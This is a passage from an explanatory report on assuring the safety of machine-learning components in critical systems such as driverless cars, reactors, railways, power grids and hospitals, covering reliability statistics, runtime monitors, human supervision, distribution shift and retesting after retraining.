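Waymo, which develops driverless cars, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 0.2 deaths on average, so human drivers would have about an 80% chance of covering it without a death. A record with no deaths over that distance would therefore provide almost no evidence about the cars' death rate. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, far more than the 275 million, but simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the causes of deaths on real roads.

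Less serious crashes happen more often, so companies can compare their rate with the human rate much sooner. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and a driverless fleet has eight in 20 million miles, compared with the 20 expected at the human rate. The 95% interval for the fleet's rate runs from about 17% to 79% of the human rate, so the company can fairly claim that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile.

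A critic can object that this result does not carry over to deaths. A car might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions at junctions and still fail, once in 50 million miles, to recognise a person lying in the road. The usual reply is that most deadly crashes start out like other crashes, so a fleet with far fewer collisions at speed should also kill fewer people. This is plausible for the kinds of crash that human drivers have, but weaker for failures peculiar to a learned model, because there is no human record to compare them with.

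The choice of human benchmark can matter more than the number of miles. Suppose the fleet in the example drives only on city streets where human drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile. The expected number of crashes at the human rate then falls from 20 to ten, and the interval runs from 35% to 158% of that rate, so the same eight crashes no longer show that the cars are safer. Reporting can bias the comparison the other way. A company's sensors record every scrape, but many drivers never report minor bumps to the police, so police figures make human drivers look better than they are. Analysts can reduce both problems by using human crash rates from similar streets and comparing only crashes serious enough for both sides to report, such as those in which an airbag opens. This leaves fewer crashes to count, which widens the intervals.

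Some companies also publish how often a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these take-overs useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions. The number can fall because the software has improved or because the drivers have become less cautious.

### Starting from justified confidence

The calculation behind the 275 million miles leaves out what engineers knew before the car went on the road. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for all of them, so parts of it have to be invented. When the tests contain few or no failures, those parts can determine the answer.

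Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking the assessor for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, together with a floor below which no real car could go. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion and reports that. After n clean miles, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required limit p is at least

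θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst case puts all the favourable belief exactly at the goal ε and all the unfavourable belief just above the limit p, where the tests have the most trouble telling them apart. Solving for n at a required confidence c gives, very nearly,

n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε).

Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the company wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal, the formula requires 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it requires 476 million miles. At 50%, it requires about 273 million, almost the same as the classical method.

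The formula also shows how much the result depends on the prior. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence in the goal needs no miles. The method protects against invented detail in the prior, but not against an assessor who starts with 90% confidence when 30% was justified.

Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying a 90% prior by how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long service. This works best for simple conventional software, which may have no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this approach carries over to learned models. Zhao and colleagues would therefore base the prior partly on a conventional safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. Much of the confidence is then in the subsystem rather than the learned component.

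The method also cannot support a claim that the car is safer than the goal ε, however many miles it drives without a failure, because the assessor's only stated belief was that the car meets the goal. Failures during the test can greatly increase the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues considered a claim that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with 43 deaths during the test. The classical method requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one, starting from 90% confidence, requires about 79 billion. The conservative figure is larger because the stated belief allows for an almost perfect car, and 43 deaths count so heavily against such a car that the assessor needs far more failure-free miles to offset them.

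Salako and Muhammad found another problem in how companies record failures. A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but a log may record only that it failed. They compared an assessor who ignores the difference with one who takes it into account, after about 900 billion correct decisions and a single failure. The first would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, and the second about 10 trillion. If the second assessor also had to allow for the possibility that one kind of failure never happens, no number of correct decisions would be enough. Both assessors used the most pessimistic prior available to them, so the first could easily have believed that the result was conservative. When the log doesn't record the kind of failure, assessors can correct for this by repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures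 between the two kinds and keeping the worst answer.

These numbers far exceed those of any real test, and a power company is unlikely to collect 900 billion decisions of any kind. Salako and Muhammad also assume that engineers have classified each decision correctly. The practical lesson is that the company should decide before the trial begins what to record about each failure.

### Evidence for each situation

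A single failure rate can hide a weakness in rare conditions. In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp propose keeping a separate account for each situation. They would collect the evidence in shadow mode, in which the model receives real inputs and produces answers but controls nothing, so an operator could learn from its failures without anyone getting hurt.

CUBICS divides the operating domain into situations, such as "rain, night" or "clear, day". For each situation it counts r successes and s failures, and turns them into three numbers:

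belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1. With no data the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as results come in. The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. If it is unclear which situation the system is in, each result is divided among the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure occurred, the failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. CUBICS then combines the results for all situations into one figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

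Herd and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 simulated cycles with known failure rates in eight situations, and the estimates moved towards the right values. They then applied it to a neural network that finds people, cars and other objects in a large public collection of driving images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
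| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure of 65.3% looks very certain, but the network found only five of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a situation that needs more data, which seems too mild. If the 22 results were independent, a network with a true success rate of 65% would do this badly in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests, so the network is almost certainly worse in these conditions. The main reason for doubt is that several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same few images.

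The study used a fixed set of images that people had already labelled, so it avoided the hardest part of shadow mode, finding out afterwards what the right answer was. The number of situations also grows quickly. The runway model's developer would need 300 separate landings without a failure in each of its 324 combinations of conditions to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence for each combination. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that CUBICS gives old results the same weight as new ones and cannot account for a situation that nobody listed.

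### Which functions supply enough demands

Whether an operator can support the claim with statistics from tests and service depends on how often the function has to act, how quickly someone can tell whether it acted correctly, and how low the failure rate has to be.

Reactor protection does badly on the first count because real demands are rare. If a plant needs an emergency trip once a year, it takes 300 years of service to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100. A hundred identical plants could do it in three years, but they would need about 300 years to exclude 1 in 10,000. Operators therefore have to simulate the demands. At one minute per test, 46,000 tests take about 32 days, which is feasible. However, the result depends on how realistic the simulated accidents are, and there are few real ones to compare them with. Learned systems that detect obstacles on a railway line have the same difficulty.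 The camera runs all day, but only obstacles count as demands, and a line with ten a year would take 30 years to produce 300.

Screening the operating points of a power grid is far more promising. A network that labels one point every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions a year, enough to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if it makes no errors and the points are independent. Points 15 minutes apart are often similar, so a careful operator would count fewer of them as independent. But the operator can check every label with the conventional calculation and run the network in shadow mode for as long as necessary.

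Medical scans fall in between. A hospital that takes 200 scans a day collects 73,000 a year, but if one scan in 200 shows the disease, only 365 of them test whether the model can find it. That is just enough to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100, provided that the model misses none. The hospital may also have to wait months to learn which patients were ill, and until then it cannot count a scan as a success or a failure.

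## The view that the claim should rest on the system around the model

A safety claim covers a whole plant, train or aircraft, so an operator may be able to support it without showing that the machine-learning model is reliable. People who hold this view surround the unproven model with simpler parts that engineers can verify by conventional means. These parts check what the model does and take over before it causes harm.

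Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this view in detail in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Engineers of conventional critical systems rely mainly on avoiding faults, which requires them to understand the system almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned models, so they would tolerate faults instead. Engineers have long used similar methods to include bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems. Real systems differ in how much their safety cases rely on the quality of the model.

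Adelard recommends a similar design. In the easiest case, the system is safe whatever the model outputs. Suppose a model sets the speed of a cooling pump, a conventional limiter keeps the speed between 60% and 80%, and engineers have shown that every speed in this range is safe. The model then cannot cause a hazard through the pump, although Adelard points out that neither could a random number generator.

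### The Simplex arrangement

A fixed limit is too crude when an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. In such cases engineers can use the Simplex architecture, which was originally developed to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which is in charge. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only needs a simple, verified way of keeping or restoring safety, so it does not have to do the same job as the learned one.

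Suppose a learned controller drives a train so as to save energy, and the train must stop before a red signal. The safe controller applies the brakes, which reduce the speed by 0.5 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the train needs v² / (2 × 0.5) = v² metres to stop. If d is the distance to the signal, the safe controller can always recover when

v² ≤ d.

The monitor has to switch before the train reaches the edge of this region, because the learned controller stays in charge until the next check. Suppose the monitor checks once a second, and the train can gain at most 0.5 metres per second in that time. A train travelling at 20 metres per second could cover 20.25 metres before the next check and reach 20.5 metres per second. It would then need 420.25 metres to stop. The monitor therefore leaves the learned controller in charge only if the signal is at least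 440.5 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

The train starts in the recoverable region. At each check, either the train will still be in the region a second later, whatever the learned controller does, or the brakes come on while the train can still stop. The train therefore never passes the signal. This proof of safety depends only on how fast the train can accelerate, not on how the learned controller works.

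Most processes have no such simple formula. The monitor may instead use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the process could reach in the near future. This calculation must finish before the next decision. Another option is a shield, which leaves the learned controller in control but rejects or changes unsafe actions. At 430 metres, a shield could let the train coast for another second but would stop it from accelerating.

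The proof depends on how hard the train can brake. If wet rails reduce braking to 0.3 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 667 metres to stop and would run past the signal. The designers therefore have to assume the worst braking in the operating domain, which moves the switching point out to about 721 metres. On dry days, the train will then brake about 280 metres earlier than necessary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) likewise notes that the safe controller may reduce performance in order to guarantee safety.

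### Monitors that depend on perception

The train's monitor needs only the train's speed and distance from a signal, which conventional equipment can measure. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system with such a monitor "assuredly guarded". Another of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a set volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when it leaves, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back.

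The problem is much harder if the hazard is a person on the track. The monitor needs to detect the person, and engineers often know of no reliable way to do this without machine learning. A verified checking program might correctly calculate that the train can stop before every obstacle on its list, but the train could still hit a person who is missing from the list. Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider such a system fully assurable, even when the checking program is perfect.

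One solution is a cruder detector that engineers can verify, such as radar linked to emergency brakes. However, Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking in cars was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. Another solution is to change the job so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception. For example, they suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track. This may suit infrastructure operators, who often control the site and can fence it off.

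A monitor also needs its own specification. Stopping the train is right at a red signal but could be fatal in a tunnel full of smoke, and the monitor will stop the train there if nobody considered smoke when writing the specification. Still, a monitor's specification is usually easier to write than the model's, because engineers only have to define the actions the monitor must prevent, not the best way to drive.

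### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check whether the model's training covered its current situation, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the rare sign from the few training images available.

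Many detectors monitor the outputs of neurons inside the network. Suppose one neuron's output averages 4 on training images of speed limit signs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a new image that the model labels as a speed limit sign produces an output of 7, which is six standard deviations above the average, the detector raises an alarm. Real detectors combine the outputs of many neurons. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor of this kind for laser-based object detection, explains that the model's own confidence is not enough because a model that misses an object may report nothing, leaving no confidence figure to check.

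Detectors of unfamiliar inputs perform much worse when those inputs resemble familiar ones. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) compared detectors set to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar images. In one test, a detector based on the model's confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while their own method missed 4.3%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran harder tests in *OpenOOD v1.5*, measuring how often a detector rated a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. One of the stronger methods scored about 96% when the unfamiliar images were clearly different, but only about 78% when they resembled the familiar ones.

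Even the 4.3% result would be hard to use on a railway. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then in 100,000 images the detector flags about 96 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. About 98% of its alarms are therefore false. At ten images a second, a false alarm would occur every two seconds on average. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the train stops, but this delays the response to a real problem.

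The model may also handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Suppose half of its failures occur on familiar images, and the detector flags these no more often than other familiar images. The detector then catches 95.7% of the failures on unfamiliar images and 5% of those on familiar images, or about 50% of all failures.

The National Academies explain why such detectors will probably never be perfect. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not respond to whatever makes a new object different. Testing the detector is also difficult, because developers who collect unfamiliar examples will usually want to train the model on them. Any estimate of the detector's error rate assumes that the unfamiliar examples in the test are representative of those in service, which nobody can check before the system is in use. Adelard advises operators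 not to rely heavily on these detectors for now.

### When the model and its monitor fail together

Suppose a model fails on 1 demand in 100, and its monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these failures. If the two fail independently, harm can result on

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

of demands, or 1 in 100,000. This calculation makes it tempting to combine an unreliable model with a good monitor.

Now suppose both of them use cameras, and fog blinds the monitor in 10% of the cases where the model fails. In the other 90%, the monitor still misses only 1 failure in 1,000. The combined figure becomes

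0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.001009,

or about 1 in 1,000. A single common cause has made the system 100 times less reliable. Improving the monitor's performance in clear weather hardly helps. If it missed only 1 failure in 10,000 there, the combined figure would still be about 1 in 1,000. Giving it a radar that works in most fog would help much more. If fog then blinded the monitor in only 1% of the model's failures, the system would fail about once in 9,100 demands.

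Different sensors remove only some of the common causes of failure. The model and the monitor may share a power supply, or their developers may have overlooked the same situation. A self-driving taxi in San Francisco once dragged a pedestrian for several yards after another car, driven by a person, had knocked the victim underneath it. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. Some situations are hard for every perception system, whatever its design.

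Measuring the overlap takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the model's failures, testers need about 3,000 independent failures, all caught. A model that fails once in 100 demands would need about 300,000 demands to produce that many. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can establish modest confidence in independence, but not enough to justify multiplying two small probabilities.

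Engineers can avoid part of this problem if the monitor is simple enough that it may have no design faults. A monitor without faults works on hard demands as well as easy ones, so the model and the monitor can fail together only if the monitor has a fault. If an assessor is 99.9% confident that it has none, the chance of a joint failure is at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. This matches the earlier figure without assuming that failures are independent. The calculation assumes only that the model's failure rate does not depend on whether the monitor has a fault. This is a strong reason to prefer a simple, verified monitor to a second neural network. However, the calculation covers only design faults, and a monitor without any still fails if fog blocks its sensor.

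### How often the monitor has to act

A more cautious monitor misses less but makes more unnecessary interventions, each of which reduces the benefit of the model. Adelard considers the extreme case of allowing a model to run only on inputs that testers have already tried. This would largely defeat the purpose of using AI, since one of its main benefits is that it can handle new inputs.

Interventions can themselves also be dangerous or expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system correctly recognises a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an unknown obstruction, so it brakes hard. They would add a layer between the two systems that also detects an unknown obstruction, but early enough for the car to change lanes.

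Nuclear power stations already use layered systems. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Engineers verify the shutdown system to the highest standard. Bloomfield and Rushby would allow machine learning in the upper layers, as long as a conventional system at the bottom supports the safety claim.

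The upper layers still matter for safety, because even a very good shutdown system sometimes fails. Suppose a learned controller takes a plant outside its safe limits once a week, and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. With 52 demands a year, it will fail about once in 192 years. If a limitation system deals with 98% of these events first, only about one a year reaches the shutdown system, which then fails about once in 9,600 years.

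The safety case therefore still needs an upper limit on how often the learned controller will place a demand on the shutdown system. This limit is far easier to demonstrate than a very low failure rate. Three years of operation without a demand are enough to exclude a rate of one or more a year at 95% confidence, if conditions stay the same. The operator can also limit repeated demands by keeping the learned controller switched off after each shutdown until engineers have found the cause.

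### Processes that cannot simply stop

Simplex works well for a train because a stopped train is usually safe. But a grid operator cannot switch off the grid without cutting off hospitals and water pumps, and a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing. Even a reactor is not completely safe after a trip, because its fuel continues to produce heat, initially at about 6% of full power. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, the cooling system has to remove about 180 megawatts at first.

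In these cases the safe controller has to keep the process running, perhaps for hours or days. This is feasible where a conventional controller already exists. For instance, if a learned model chooses the cheapest settings for a grid, operators can return to the conventional method and pay more for electricity. If the operator chose machine learning because no conventional program could do the task, there may be no adequate fallback. Adelard expects the system will then usually have to hand control to a person.

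Sometimes the process can stay in a safe state only for a limited time. An aircraft whose runway detector fails can break off the landing and climb away, but it has to land before its fuel runs out. If fog caused the failure, the next attempt may fail for the same reason. The safety case therefore has to include a second way to land, such as by radio guidance or at another airport with clear weather.

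### People as monitors

People can notice problems that no designer anticipated, but they are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Other students had an aid that normally announced such events. When it missed these events, the students responded to only 59% of them, although their instruments still showed them.

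Experts make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

These results greatly change the earlier calculation. If a model fails on 1 demand in 100 and a person misses 3% of its failures, the pair fails about once in 3,300 demands. If the person misses 41%, as the students did, the pair fails about once in 240. Neither experiment reproduces a control room, where staff have more training and procedures. But a real model might also make mistakes much less often than the ones in these experiments, which would give staff less reason to stay alert. Staff may also start to ignore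 the monitor if it often raises false alarms.

Drivers also need time to take over from automation. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds with no other task and 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h covers nearly 800 metres. A design that allows only the median time gives half of drivers too little time to respond.

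Even a quick response can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 1989 Kegworth crash, in which one of an airliner's engines was damaged and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew that cabin air came from the right engine in earlier versions of the aircraft, so they shut that engine down. In this version the air came from the left engine, which was the damaged one. It later failed, and the crash killed 47 people. Several instruments had correctly indicated that the problem was in the left engine.

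Human supervision is more credible when the process is slow and the person can check the answer independently. Its credibility also depends on which answers the person checks. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trial discussions between regulators and nuclear companies, describes a proposal to use a model to inspect X-ray films of welds. A radiographer would review the films with defects that need action, but only a sample of those the model had cleared. If the sample were 5%, a defect the model missed would have a 95% chance of escaping review. The sample can show how often the model misses defects, but gives little protection against a leak from any particular weld.

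### Early proposals in the nuclear industry

ONR is cautiously positive about architectural approaches. In April 2026 it reported early signs that, for some uses, operators may be able to show that a system with an AI component is safe enough if they design the whole system suitably. It said the report was not a formal regulatory position. The findings came from discussions about weld inspection and nuclear waste, and ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation.

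One of the waste proposals shows how such a design might work. A camera-based model picks out certain items for sorting, a job that people now do by eye. It currently detects about 80% of them, far too low a rate for a safety function by itself. A conventional gamma detector then checks the radioactivity of the selected items. Poor lighting might cause the model to make errors, but it does not affect the detector, which measures radiation rather than light.

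However, the detector checks only the items that the model has found. If the remaining items stay in the more strictly controlled waste category, missing 20% mainly costs money. If they go to a less protected store, a missed item could be a safety failure that the gamma detector cannot catch. The operator would therefore have to specify a safe default for everything the model overlooks. Current practice also sets a high standard, because ONR reports that the existing manual process, which combines careful inspection with gamma checks, puts no items in the wrong category.

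## Whether evidence survives new conditions and new versions

A power station can run for decades, while engineers usually test a model for weeks or months. Sensors age, operators change how they run the plant, and developers retrain the model. These changes affect some kinds of evidence more than others. Test results and development records apply to one version of a model, and they support a reliability claim only while operating conditions resemble the test conditions. A proof about a network also applies to one version, but it holds for every input in the region it covers, however often each input occurs. The braking proof for the learned train controller still holds after any retraining, but it no longer holds if the brakes wear beyond the assumed worst case.

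### Three ways conditions can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it processes in service. The National Academies note that learning methods have traditionally assumed a single, unchanging distribution and break down when it changes. The National Academies describe a drone race in which a learned controller beat a human champion by half a second, but human champions won easily after the organisers altered the track slightly.

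Sometimes only the inputs change. If a railway replaces the cameras on its trains, a person on the track will look different in the images, but the old labels remain correct. The developers mainly need to add pictures from the new cameras.

In other cases the right answer to the same input changes. A cold Tuesday in March normally means high electricity demand, but not if the government has just closed most businesses. More data from before the change will not help, because the model would learn answers that are no longer right.

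The mix of cases can also change. Suppose a water company's model flags 90% of audio recordings from leaking pipes and 5% of those from intact ones. If 10% of the pipes leak, two-thirds of the flagged pipes are leaking. After the company replaces its worst pipes, only 1% leak, and the share of flagged pipes that are leaking falls to about 15%. Repair crews now dig up mostly intact pipes, although the model is no worse at recognising either kind. This is the easiest change to allow for, because the company can recalculate this share from the two original rates.

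Engineers design conventional systems to work across their whole operating environment. Adelard points out that a learned component tends to do better on inputs that were common in its training data, so a description of its operating environment has to include how often each input occurs. Developers may get better performance now from training data that closely match today's plant, but more varied data may give a less accurate model that copes better when the plant changes.

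### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can perform very differently when conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. In the early stages, infections grow at a rate of

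β − 1/D,

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A model with β = 0.5 and D = 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. Both fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 58%.

The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's standard score was not a useful predictor of how well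 it would do on the pixelated images. A much larger classifier averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies also varied far more on them than on the standard test.

They found a similar effect when they tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the copies gave almost equally accurate probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, so some of the variation was chance, but a statistical test suggested that chance did not explain all of it.

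A new camera reduces accuracy by different amounts in different copies, so a hospital has to measure the loss for the copy it actually uses, and again after each retraining. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, in which developers state how the model must behave and then design inputs to check this. For a runway detector, developers might compare its outputs on pictures of the same runway with and without snow. They could train several copies and keep one that passes, and the results suggest that this need not reduce the standard score. But developers can only write stress tests for changes they have thought of.

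### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

Grid operators can store little electricity, so they plan production from forecasts of demand. The French electricity company EDF mainly uses a model that adds up the separate effects of factors such as temperature, the time of year, and the previous day's demand. The model's forecasts are usually wrong by about 1%. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) report that the error rose to about 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown in March 2020, and that experts had to correct the forecasts. At a demand of 50 gigawatts, the typical error would have grown from 0.5 to 2.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large reactors.

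Most of the inputs, including the temperature and the date, were normal for March, but people used electricity on weekdays much as they normally did on Saturdays. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might have flagged the previous day's low demand, but it could not have supplied the right forecast.

Obst and colleagues, who work for EDF, tried letting the model adapt. In one method they multiplied each effect f by an adjustable factor θ, so that

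forecast = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃ + …

After each observation, a standard procedure called a Kalman filter adjusts the factors in proportion to the latest error. Large adjustments help the model react quickly to a sudden change, but in normal times they also make it follow random noise. The researchers therefore set the filter to allow for a sudden change at the start of the lockdown. They also used data from Italy, where the lockdown had begun about a week earlier, to anticipate the change in France. They report that their methods brought accuracy close to its pre-pandemic level. But they had hindsight, and a grid operator would have to decide at the time that the old pattern no longer held.

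*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) estimated that adding data on people's movements might improve forecasts during lockdowns by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The lockdown data later caused the opposite problem. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) examined forecasts for up to a year ahead in France and Germany. A model forecasting in spring 2020 treated the low demand as permanent, so its forecasts stayed unrealistically low for much of the following year. When the researchers gave the model the lockdown dates, its forecast for normal periods returned to its earlier range, but the paper still describes such breaks as difficult to capture.

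In the French case, the frozen model failed and the adaptive ones did better, which is a problem for anyone who wants to freeze every model in a safety role. A possible compromise is to freeze the rule for updating and set limits on the factors. Since the forecast is a weighted sum, engineers can calculate the highest and lowest forecasts that those limits allow for any input. Adelard would accept continuous learning only where the system can tolerate anything the model might learn to do, and an operator could meet that condition by showing that the grid can cope with every forecast in the range. This would be much harder for a neural network that can change millions of weights.

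### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The American company Epic Systems sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its AUC, which is how often it gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report an AUC of 0.63, which they call substantially worse than Epic's own figure.

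Different patients are one possible reason for the gap, and different definitions of sepsis are another. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. A hospital that needed to know whether the model would warn doctors in time could therefore be given an accurate figure that did not measure this.

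Epic replied, in a statement quoted by Healthcare IT News, that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold also misses more patients with sepsis. Raising it does not change the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own three test sites. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

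The new version is clearly better, but its performance still depends on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff had to set the alert at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's setting, the Michigan hospital would have caught fewer than 60%. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. These results leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which the model needs for a reliable early score.

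Each of the four health systems had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the study in effect tested four versions. A fifth hospital can reasonably expect the same method to give useful results, but it has to test its own version to know how often that version fails. Better evidence protects patients only if someone acts on it. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

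### What a new version inherits

After updating a conventional program, engineers use an impact assessment to decide which tests to repeat. Retraining a neural network can change any of its answers, so Adelard expects engineers to have to repeat all the testing after a change in the data, the model or the training method, and possibly the hazard analysis if the tests reveal new kinds of error. Replacing a conventional part, such as a sensor, can cause similar problems because it may change the model's inputs.

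Full retesting takes a long time when the required reliability is high. Running the simulated demands for a reactor trip takes about 32 days, so an operator who retrained the model every month would never finish testing a version before replacing it. Evidence from service also accumulates too slowly. The network that screens a grid's operating points makes about 2,900 decisions a month, which is slightly too few to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, even if all of them are independent and correct.

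The simplest remedy is to freeze the model and retrain it only when there is a strong reason. This suits a stable process, such as recognising defects with the same X-ray equipment, and it lets evidence accumulate. It works badly when the right answers are changing, as they were during the lockdowns.

A second option is a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that every new version must pass. It should include all known past failures, and developers should compare versions case by case, because the average can improve even when a new version introduces errors. The set is good at catching old problems that return, but no better than any other sample of its size at catching new ones. If retraining introduces an error that affects 1 input in 1,000, a set of 1,000 independent cases has about a 63% chance of including at least one affected input. Developers who use the set to guide corrections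 also need fresh cases for the final test.

An operator can reuse more of the old evidence by running both versions on the same inputs. The new version can be wrong only where the old one gave the same wrong answer or where the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreements in which the new version is wrong.

Suppose the old grid network fails on at most 0.1% of operating points. Engineers run the old and new versions on 100,000 points, and the outputs differ on 400. They check only those 400 and find the new version wrong on 20. The new failure rate is then at most about 0.12%, plus an allowance for sampling error. This method requires much less checking, but it still needs many inputs, and it works only if the 0.1% limit still holds under current conditions.

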